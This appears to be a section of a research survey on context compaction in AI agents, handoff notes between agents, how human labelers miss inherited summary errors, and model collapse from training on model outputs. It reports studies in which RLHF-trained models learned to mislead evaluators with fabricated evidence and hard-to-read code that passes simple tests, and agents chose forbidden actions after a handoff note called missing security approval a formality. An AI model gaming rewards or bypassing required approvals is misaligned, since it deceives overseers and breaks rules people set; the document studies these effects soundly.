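The theory doesn't imply that short summaries always fail, and a real summary can be much worse than the theory requires. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told it that later questions would only ask whether an address was on the list, and half of the 200 addresses they then asked about were. For $N$ items and a summary of $B$ bits, the lowest possible error rate on this test is about

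$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, 2^{-B/N}.$$

Claude's summaries of the address list had about 14,000 bits, so the error rate could have been as low as 26%. It was between 50.5% and 55.5% in three runs, no better than guessing, because the summaries mostly described the kinds of address on the list. When Claude could see the full list, its error rate was 2%. According to the formula, a summary of about 70,000 bits, roughly a hundredth of the list's length, could match that. The test shows that a model may summarize badly even when it knows what the questions will be about, although few agents need to memorize thousands of addresses.

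### Facts and decisions

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how many individual facts remain after compaction. They invented pharmacology results, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target, and had four models summarize them. The table gives the share of questions that each model then answered correctly:

| Model | Full text | 2 times shorter | 5 times shorter | 10 times shorter | 20 times shorter |
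|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

Zahn and Chana conclude that prose summaries inevitably lose facts, whichever model writes them. Their conclusion is convincing at high compression but not at 2x, because each fact was a full sentence of nearly 90 characters, and a model could have kept all the facts in half the space by putting them in a table. The figures are also noisy. In a separate test that shortened the text 36.7 times, Claude answered 40% of 20 questions correctly, far more than you would expect from this table.

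In that test, Claude said it didn't have the other 60% of the facts and never made one up. Lost decisions were harder to notice. Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual project rules in an 88-turn conversation, such as retrying a failed request 7 times instead of the default 3. On average, 91% of the rules remained intact after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. When a rule was lost, the model followed the usual default without any sign of doubt. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to look it up, as it could with a fact it knows it lacks.

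Total compression also rose, from 9 times to 17 and then 31, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting a summary does more damage than writing an equally short one from the original conversation.

### Losing track of the task

Agents can also do worse after compaction even when they could easily look up every lost fact. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent can query again at any time. MiniMax-M3 was both the agent and the writer of the summaries, using the compaction method of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Min and colleagues compared these summaries with *truncation*, which deletes the oldest steps and keeps the latest ones word for word.

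In one test, they took the final decision from each run that had included a compaction. They gave the model three versions of the history leading up to it and sampled ten next actions for each. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens for the shortened versions, the results were as follows:

| What the model read | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
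| Truncated history | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

After reading a summary, the model more often continued working or gave an unnecessary answer. Min and colleagues argue that it had not only lost facts but also misjudged where it was in the task. But truncating the history to the last few steps worked better than even keeping all of it, perhaps because a model that sees only those steps is quicker to stop. The test used only moments when a run was about to end, so it wouldn't detect an agent that stops too early.

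Another test covered decisions throughout the runs. For each version of the history, Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions without carrying them out, and measured how far their distribution $p$ was from the distribution $q$ under the full history:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

For example, if the full history leads the model to open a file 70% of the time and stop 30% of the time, and a summary makes both equally likely, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.2. After a correction for random variation, the distance was 0.149 when the model read an old summary followed by the recent steps word for word. It was 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps instead, and 0.289 when they were missing. Summarizing the recent steps therefore increased the distance about 60% as much as deleting them did.

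These differences also affected the agent's next actions. Min and colleagues restored the apps to the same state and let the agent take up to five actions, with or without the latest compaction. Compaction made the apps reject the agent's first action about 11 percentage points more often. It also led the agent to repeat more of its earlier calls.

The summary may have left out information or misreported progress, or the model may have failed to use the information it contained. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes. Distribution shift may also contribute, since a prose summary looks different from the list of actions and results that an agent usually reads. To test that, they would have to give the model the same information in both formats.

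On whole tasks, neither summaries nor truncation was consistently better. On 147 tasks, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better when the limit was between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 72.8% of the time with summaries and 42.2% with truncation. On 168 test tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens, it succeeded 85.7% of the time with its full history, 71.4% with OpenClaw's summaries and 63.7% with truncation. But Kimi K2.7 Code did better on the same test tasks with truncation (58.3%) than with OpenClaw's summaries (46.1%).

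Better instructions for writing the summaries recovered some of the loss. Min and colleagues generated three summaries at each of 12 compactions and let the agent continue from each. A model then revised the instructions after seeing which summaries had led to fewer rejected or repeated actions. MiniMax-M3's success rate on the test tasks rose from 71.4% to 77.1%. With the same instructions, Kimi's rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with its full history. So a large part of the loss came from how the models wrote their summaries. The limit was far tighter than in most real agents, which compact less often and have room for longer summaries.

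### When a requirement becomes a remark

Agents write similar notes when they hand work over to another agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a document can't go to an outside company because security approval is missing. The handoff note still mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, so the next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

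Sun and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks. In every case they analyzed, a reviewing model had correctly identified the problem. A model then wrote the handoff note, and another call to a model chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. They compared five kinds of handoff, with 48 cases of each:

| Handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
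|---|---|---|
| Original requirement passed on | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal note | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed note | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive compression in several steps | 100% | 79.2% |

The handoffs differed in wording and format as well as length, so the increase isn't due to compression alone. The light summaries had weakened some requirements before any agent took a forbidden action, so a developer who checked only the actions would have missed the problem.

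Sun and colleagues tested possible repairs by giving each of 64 notes to two versions of the acting agent. With the notes unchanged, the agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. This fell to zero when the researchers restored four details: that the work must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime. Telling the agents to check for authorization instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but it left the notes unchanged, so a later agent without that instruction could still make the mistake. In a separate test, just labeling the problem as a reason to stop reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the missing condition reduced it to 73.4%.

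These results show how a requirement can lose its force, but not how often this happens in real work. The acting agents had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and to ignore mere caveats, so a weakened note was likely to lead to a forbidden action. A more cautious agent might have asked to see the policy.

### Keeping the original words

One alternative is to shorten the history without rewriting it. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that keeps the task description and the most recent turns in full. From older turns, it keeps the first part of the model's reasoning, a short form of each tool call, and tool results of up to 500 characters. If the agent needs a longer result again, it can repeat the call. At the next compaction, the program discards these excerpts and takes new ones from the turns since then, so errors from repeated rewriting can't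 build up.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), real software problems (SWE-bench) and speeding up graphics-chip programs (KernelBench). The table shows results and average cost per task for Kimi models.

| Method | Terminal-Bench solved | SWE-bench solved | KernelBench speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 55.5% ($0.26) | 70.3% ($0.18) | 3.47 times ($8.10) |
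| Sliding window (latest turns only) | not tested | 72.8% ($0.26) | 2.86 times ($21.52) |
| CliffCompaction | 61.4% ($0.19) | 71.3% ($0.19) | 3.58 times ($8.32) |

On KernelBench, summaries of summaries came very close to CliffCompaction and cost slightly less. Sessions could exceed a million tokens, so summaries of summaries should have done worst there if they were a serious problem. The agent could reread its code from files, which probably made a poor summary less harmful.

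Developers compact because a summary is a cheap way to continue a run, even if it isn't the most accurate one. A model rereads its context at every step, and this rereading accounted for 78% of the cost in one set of Terminal-Bench runs without compaction. Providers charge much less for text they have just processed, but a sliding window loses this discount because it keeps changing the beginning of the context. Without compaction, 98% of one model's KernelBench runs reached the context limit before completing 200 steps.

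After two compactions, CliffCompaction keeps nothing from an older turn unless the agent has mentioned it again, a weakness that these benchmarks hardly test. It keeps the original task description but may lose a rule that the user adds halfway through. Rewriting can also save space. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that for some questions, a method that can only keep or drop items needs $\log_2 n$ times as much space as one that can write anything. For example, recording which of 1,024 possible items appeared in a session takes 1,024 bits with a list of yes-or-no marks, but can take 10,240 bits if the method keeps the items themselves.

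### Looking things up again

Software can also store facts outside the context, where compaction can't change them. Zahn and Chana saved each fact in a database under its subject and the property it described, along with its source. A model turned each question into a database search and wrote an answer from the result. Every answer in their main tests was correct, however much they had compressed the conversation. Each question cost about $0.002, compared with $0.57 when the model read 7,000 facts in its context.

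A database works well for clear facts that someone knows to ask about, but accuracy fell to 80% when questions used unusual wording. A project rule in the database also won't help an agent that never looks for it, so important rules may need to stay in the context permanently. In real conversations, a model also has to decide which statements to save before it knows which ones will matter. A database gives it more room than a summary does, but it can still miss something.

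An agent can avoid choosing what to leave out if it keeps the original text and searches it later. Chai and colleagues tested this on LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about past conversations of roughly 115,000 tokens. With the full history in view, a model answered 86.6% correctly. With room for only 32,000 tokens, it scored 45.6% from a summary alone and 86.2% when it could also read relevant passages from the original. The model read its own summary in both 32,000-token tests, so this is good evidence that most of the failures came from missing information.

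Retrieval helped less in agent sessions of a million tokens, where success rose only from 32% to 42%. Finding the right passage is harder in such a long record, and some tasks depend on many passages at once. Reading the passages also takes time. On LongMemEval-S, preparing for each answer took about 10.6 seconds, not counting the time to write the summary.

KVMem, the method Chai and colleagues propose, avoids most of this delay by saving the model's internal calculations for older text and loading the relevant ones when needed. It cut the wait to about half a second with nearly the same accuracy (85.6%), and success on the million-token sessions reached 50%. But it requires control over the software that runs the model, so developers who can use a model only through a company's API can't add it themselves.

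## Do human labelers notice errors inherited from earlier stages?

An agent that loses a rule when its context is compacted carries on without any sign of doubt, so someone else has to notice the loss. When developers train a model with human feedback, labelers have to notice such errors. Suppose an early summary of a story wrongly has the heroine burn her letter, and a labeler judges a later summary built on it. For the labeler's judgment to correct the model, the labeler must have a way to see the error and must notice it, and the judgment must then change the model in the right direction. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

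### What the labeling rules let people see

In the 2021 book project, Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge each summary only against the text the model had read. For the lowest-level summaries, this was a passage of the novel, and for higher-level ones, it was a set of model-written summaries. If those summaries wrongly said the letter was burned, a higher-level summary that repeated the error would have counted as accurate. One that correctly said the heroine mislaid the letter would have counted as inaccurate, even if the model had drawn on its knowledge of a famous plot. The rule therefore hid inherited errors and treated corrections as mistakes.

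Labelers noticed, for example, that the model had used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which is true in *Star Wars* but wasn't mentioned in the passage. A labeler can catch such an addition by comparing the summary with the passage. At the next level, that summary is part of the input, so Leia's name would already be there and the same comparison wouldn't show that the model had added it.

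Labelers can still notice contradictions. If the letter is burned in one summary and the heroine rereads it in the next, the labeler knows that something is wrong, but not which summary to believe. Labelers were told to show uncertainty in square brackets, such as "[maybe]". They agreed with each other less when they considered the input less coherent, so obvious errors can show up as disagreement. But a false statement that fits the rest of the input wouldn't lower agreement, so labelers could all agree and still be wrong about the book.

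Wu and colleagues thought that letting labelers consult the original text might have helped, but GPT-3's context was limited, and the change would also have complicated the software and made labeling harder. The extra reading would increase with each level, up to the whole book at the top of the tree. Labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, so reading the 10 to 13 passages covered by a first-level merge would take roughly half an hour. Comparing three summaries took 10 to 15 minutes in total.

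For the final evaluation, labelers read whole books, and they noticed much more. Besides the confused characters described earlier, they caught outside knowledge in the summaries, such as a real actor's name in place of a fictional actor's. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better. But the team didn't count the errors or ask people who hadn't read the book to judge the same summaries, so we can't tell how many errors the rule had hidden.

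### Checking summaries against a book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided much of the cost of reading by hiring people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. The 14 readers covered 26 books from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarized each book by merging summaries in a tree, and GPT-4 split the results into 3,158 separate claims. The readers checked every claim with the book's text at hand:

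| Model | Tokens per passage | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

Only five of the 130 summaries had every claim marked faithful. In one false claim, a mother confronts another woman after discovering that the woman has sold her daughter's manuscript. The novel has no such confrontation, but the claim is clear and plausible, so a labeler who saw only other summaries would have no reason to doubt it. The proofreaders who marked confusing sentences in *BooookScore* hadn't read the books either, and probably would not have marked this one.

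Checking claims can be hard even with the text available. Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims and found that the book directly contradicted 37%, while half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. One reader could tell immediately whether a broad claim was true but struggled to find a quotation to prove it. Checking took about 11 hours per book, or more than five minutes per claim, in addition to the time readers had already spent reading the novel.

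*FABLES* is good evidence that informed readers find many errors, but it doesn't show how many they miss, because nobody knew all the errors in advance. The study also doesn't separate inherited errors from new ones. For an average book, GPT-4 merged summaries of about 60 passages and GPT-4 Turbo merged summaries of only one or two, yet GPT-4 made fewer unfaithful claims. The models differ too much for this to show that merging is harmless.

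### When the source is in view

Planted errors give a better estimate of what people miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other labelers then listed every problem they could find. They had the original passage, a few thousand tokens long, and no time limit, but found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. Natural errors may be easier to find, since nobody has tried to hide them. Labelers were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have lowered the figure.

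Tone also matters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check model responses to three kinds of request: summarizing a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious and others authoritative. The workers could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves:

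| Style of response | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, workers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The last two columns are the closest to a summarizer's situation, because a request to summarize an article includes the article. The workers could compare the response with that text, but they still reported far fewer problems than the researchers did, especially when the response was worded confidently. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, so the differences between styles in their columns could be partly due to chance, but the gap between workers and researchers is too large for chance alone to explain. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings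 weren't strictly unbiased.

This could be a particular problem in a pipeline if later stages remove signs of doubt, because an uncertain statement may then reach the labeler as a confident one. In an experiment described earlier, Claude Haiku dropped the word "perhaps" when it edited a student's essay. However, Hosking and colleagues tested single responses, not chains.

Two people looking for the same kinds of error often mark different things. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of summaries. Their overlap was 0.20 on one measure and 0.34 on another, where 1 means complete agreement. Each may have missed errors that the other found, or they may have disagreed about what counts as an error.

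If each labeler misses most errors, a majority vote catches even fewer than a single labeler does. If three labelers work independently and each notices an error 27% of the time, as in the test with planted flaws, at least two of them will notice it only about 18% of the time, while at least one will notice it 61% of the time. Acting on any single report therefore finds many more errors, but it also lets through every labeler's false alarms, so someone has to check the reports.

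### Recognizing a style

People can be very good at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed annotators 300 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by models. Each model-written article had the same title as a human one. Five annotators who often used language models for writing took part in every test, without any training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. Having a model paraphrase its articles to disguise them didn't help fool the group.

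Four other annotators, who rarely or never used language models for writing, judged the first 60 articles:

| Annotators | Model-written articles recognized | Human articles wrongly called model-written | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |
| Others | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |

The second group did about as well as guessing but was nearly as confident as the frequent users. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine, whereas the frequent users knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The groups were small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer. One of the five also recognized only 16.7% of articles by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the versions rewritten to sound more human, so the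 skill may need updating as models change.

Readers who can recognize a style may still miss a changed fact. Stylistic clues occur throughout a text, so an experienced reader, who already knows what they look like, can miss several and still be right. A false date may be a single word, and the reader needs the correct date to compare it with. A majority vote therefore helps with recognizing style, because most experienced readers see the clues, but it can discard the report when only one reader notices a factual error.

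In a summarizing pipeline, a model writes everything above the leaves. A labeler who recognizes this can't tell from that alone which sentence is false. Being suspicious of all the text might make the labeler check more carefully, but Russell and colleagues didn't test that.

Some stylistic artifacts are also visible only across many texts. Opening with "Elizabeth reflects" looks fine in a single summary but is clearly a problem when a hundred summaries do it. Labelers who judge one pair at a time may eventually notice the pattern, but they can't report it by choosing between two summaries that both open this way.

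### Do their judgments correct the model?

The same difficulty applies to factual errors. In a comparison, the model writes both attempts from the same input, so both may repeat the same inherited error. Suppose the labeler notices it and would take $\delta$ off the score of any summary that contains it. Under the usual formula for a reward model, the probability of choosing the first summary over the second is then

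$$\sigma\big((r_1 - \delta) - (r_2 - \delta)\big) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

When two summaries share an error inherited from their input, the labeler penalizes both equally, so the choice between them contains no information about the error. Wu and colleagues also asked labelers to rate the input's coherence, which would let labelers report a shared problem, but they collected these ratings for diagnosis and future experiments.

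If only one of the summaries being compared contains the error, the labeler's choice can penalize that summary. But in the book project, reinforcement learning treated each summary as a separate task, so a penalty on a merged summary wasn't applied to the leaf summary where the error began. The same model wrote both, so what it learned from the penalty might have carried over to leaf summaries, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. They also had labelers highlight the exact words that were wrong or incoherent. Training on these highlights first didn't produce a better starting point for a reward model, though they describe the attempt as very exploratory.

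Judging upper-level summaries against the book would also have a drawback, because a model that faithfully merged false summaries would get a low score even though it couldn't check them against the book. It might learn to check whether its inputs are consistent, but it might also learn to be vague or to guess. Giving the model access to the book would let it raise its score by checking the summaries instead.

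Overall scores are also a weak signal of errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers check responses for errors and a different group give each response a single score. Factual errors and misrepresented requests lowered the score, but much less than refusals to answer. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore learn only a small penalty for false statements, even when labelers recognize them.

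Training can then make the remaining errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests.

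Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They were paid more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows how often they accepted an output when both versions were wrong:

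| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than flipping a coin between the two answers. They tried just as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

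When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which supports their explanation that the models exploited weaknesses in the reward. But the time limit was too short for evaluators to read the passages in full, so they had to depend on the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time would have solved the problem. The experiment also didn't involve a pipeline, where a false statement that one labeler approves can become part of the text that the next labeler checks accuracy against.

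### Do model-written critiques help?

A model can help labelers by suggesting what might be wrong. In the test with planted flaws, Saunders and colleagues showed some labelers up to eight model-written critiques. These labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without critiques, and took little extra time.

Labelers who saw the critiques were about as careful in what they reported as those who didn't. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% without assistance. Assisted labelers also wrote more criticisms. They made 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the additional criticisms concerned missing information. Reports of inaccuracies, which matter more for inherited errors, increased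 only modestly.

The critic also had access to the passage. If it had read only a false summary, then like the labelers in the book project, it could have pointed out a contradiction but not a plausible false statement. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had developed other kinds of assistance, including debates between models and automatically written tests, but that most researchers hadn't evaluated them on subtle, misleading errors.

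False alarms can outweigh the benefit of finding more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models as reviewers, so its figures may not apply to people. Giving these reviewers a detailed record of how the work was done reduced missed errors from 1.4% to 0%, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. With 500 flawed and 500 correct items, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% of the items were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be at least 285 times as harmful. Labeling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

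### Does detection get worse with every stage?

No published study seems to measure how well people detect an error after one, two or more stages. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) comes closest, but it tested programs rather than people. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in financial reports produced by a chain of four model calls. For example, if the first stage reports Boeing's costs as \$71.2 billion instead of \$63.1 billion, the second may calculate a false growth rate, the third may blame it on supply problems, and the fourth may approve the result because it is consistent.

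GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims at each stage without seeing the source. A separate program compared the numbers with correct ones:

| Stage | GPT-4o found | Number-matching program found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extracting figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| 2. Calculating changes and ratios | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| 3. Writing the report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| 4. Reviewing it | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes errors harder to detect. That is plausible, since a false growth rate is harder to check than the number behind it. But some of the planted errors may have dropped out of the text. In a second experiment, using a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. To know whether detection got worse, we would need the detection rate among errors still present in some form.

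In the second experiment, checking the numbers after every stage reduced the survival rate of planted errors to 16.2%, while a check at the end left it at 58.4%. This isn't a fair comparison of early and late detection, because the end check could only report errors, with no later stage to correct them. The first of the three checks caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

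Errors that were caught also weren't always corrected. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the checks removed the false number but the next stage didn't supply the right one, which left a gap in the report. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) similarly found that a model pipeline could detect damaged evidence at one stage without recovering at the next.

Researchers could test whether labelers notice inherited errors by taking correct leaf summaries of a book and planting one error in each of many copies, such as a swapped name, a changed event or a dropped "perhaps". A model would then merge each copy through several levels, and researchers would check whether the error remained in any form. Labelers would judge summaries from different levels, but each labeler would see a given story only once. Some would see only the model's direct input, some would also see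 the original passages, and some would get critiques from a model with access to those passages. Labelers would also judge summaries without planted errors, so that researchers could measure how often they raise false alarms.

The researchers would need roughly 110 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between detection rates of 27% and 45%, and more if many judgments concerned the same book. They could also ask labelers to choose between a summary with the error and a repaired version, train a reward model on those choices, and test whether the model gives higher scores to the repaired versions of new summaries.

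## Does fine-tuning a model on its own outputs strengthen its quirks?

Developers can fine-tune each new version of a model on text from the previous version, without labelers to correct the model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argue in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that doing this indiscriminately for many generations causes *model collapse*, in which models gradually lose information about the original data.

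### How repeated fitting loses variety

Collapse also happens with models far simpler than a language model. Suppose heights in a town follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher measures ten people and fits a normal curve to the results. The researcher then draws ten new heights at random from that curve, fits a second curve to those, and keeps repeating the process, so every curve after the first is fitted only to generated heights.

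The usual estimate of the variance is right on average, but the errors multiply. If one fit is 20% too high and the next is 20% too low, the variance ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original value. With samples of $n$ heights, the logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/(n-1)$ per generation on average. In a typical chain, the standard deviation shrinks as follows:

| Generations | 10 heights each time | 100 heights each time |
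|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 5.6 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 50 | 0.6 cm | 7.8 cm |
| 100 | 0.03 cm | 6.0 cm |

Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size, the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1. A few rare chains with a very large spread keep the average variance at its starting value, so averaging over many chains would hide the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single chain, since training a large model many times is too expensive.

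Rare events disappear first. Something that happens once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent and the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, the event can never return. Real models add other errors because they may be unable to represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

The process can be very slow, however. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that in a simple model of this kind, the expected time until only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the sample size. With a million samples per generation, this takes roughly a million generations, though rare outcomes vanish much sooner.

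For their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model read each 64-token block of the real text and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on this dataset and wrote another. Every generation continued the same real passages, so the prompts did not become stranger and the damage came from the targets.

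The model's *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on real text. It rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations without original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity stayed below about 42. These runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained data wasn't the only difference. By the ninth generation without original data, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

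### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't normally delete their old data. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The table shows the loss on the original kind of story, where lower is better:

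| Model | First generation | Fourth, stories added | Fourth, stories replaced | Tenth, stories replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, stories written at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

A loss of 1.82 is a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 is about 18. Adding stories also gives the later models more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old stories with a larger number of new ones. GPT-2's loss at the fourth generation was then 2.18, so more data explains only part of the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so keeping the original dataset protected the models even though no person had written it.

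They also give a proof for *linear regression*, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each model supplies the answers that the next one trains on, with fresh random noise. If $E_1$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_n = n E_1 \ \text{(replacing)}, \qquad E_n = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} E_1 \ \text{(adding)}.$$

When old data is kept, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the total. Its noise moves the model $1/i$ as far as it would if the batch were used alone, so it adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error.

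| Generations | Replacing | Replacing with a growing dataset | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Collapse or Thrive* confirms that fully replacing the training data with model outputs leads to collapse in other settings. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports that adding the outputs to existing data also prevents collapse in language model fine-tuning.

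The two sides make different assumptions. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem assumes that each generation discards all earlier data and draws a sample of fixed size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound assumes that the original data stays forever, that every batch has the same size, that a straight line is the right kind of model, and that the new errors are random. Random errors partly cancel, but a quirk pushes in the same direction every time. If each new batch were off by the same amount $\delta$, their formula for the fitted line would give a total shift of

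$$\delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is about $1.9\,\delta$ after 10 generations and $4.2\,\delta$ after 100. It grows slowly but has no limit, so keeping the original data protects much better against random errors than against a consistent bias.

Other results suggest that the protection has limits. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses became rarer. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even when the original data is kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes another proof in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with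 a bound on the error, because a bounded error can still stop falling.

Developers can't train on everything they have collected. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) think the most realistic assumption is that developers train on a fixed-size sample of old and new data combined. They add that much of the synthetic text a model trains on will come from other companies' models. In their experiments, training on other models' outputs could teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but it could also make the models more alike.

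### Why picking the likeliest answer is less stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain when a consistent bias grows. For example, suppose a dataset contains photographs of women who work in healthcare, two thirds of them labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If enough of these photographs are added to double the size of the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A classifier that picks labels at random in the original proportions leaves the share at 67%.

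The first classifier is right 67% of the time and the second only 56%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the one that distorts the dataset. Writing habits can be distorted in the same way. Suppose a model opens 40% of its summaries with "[X] reflects" and the rest in many different ways. If it always used its most likely opening, all its summaries would begin that way, and so would the summaries used to train the next model.

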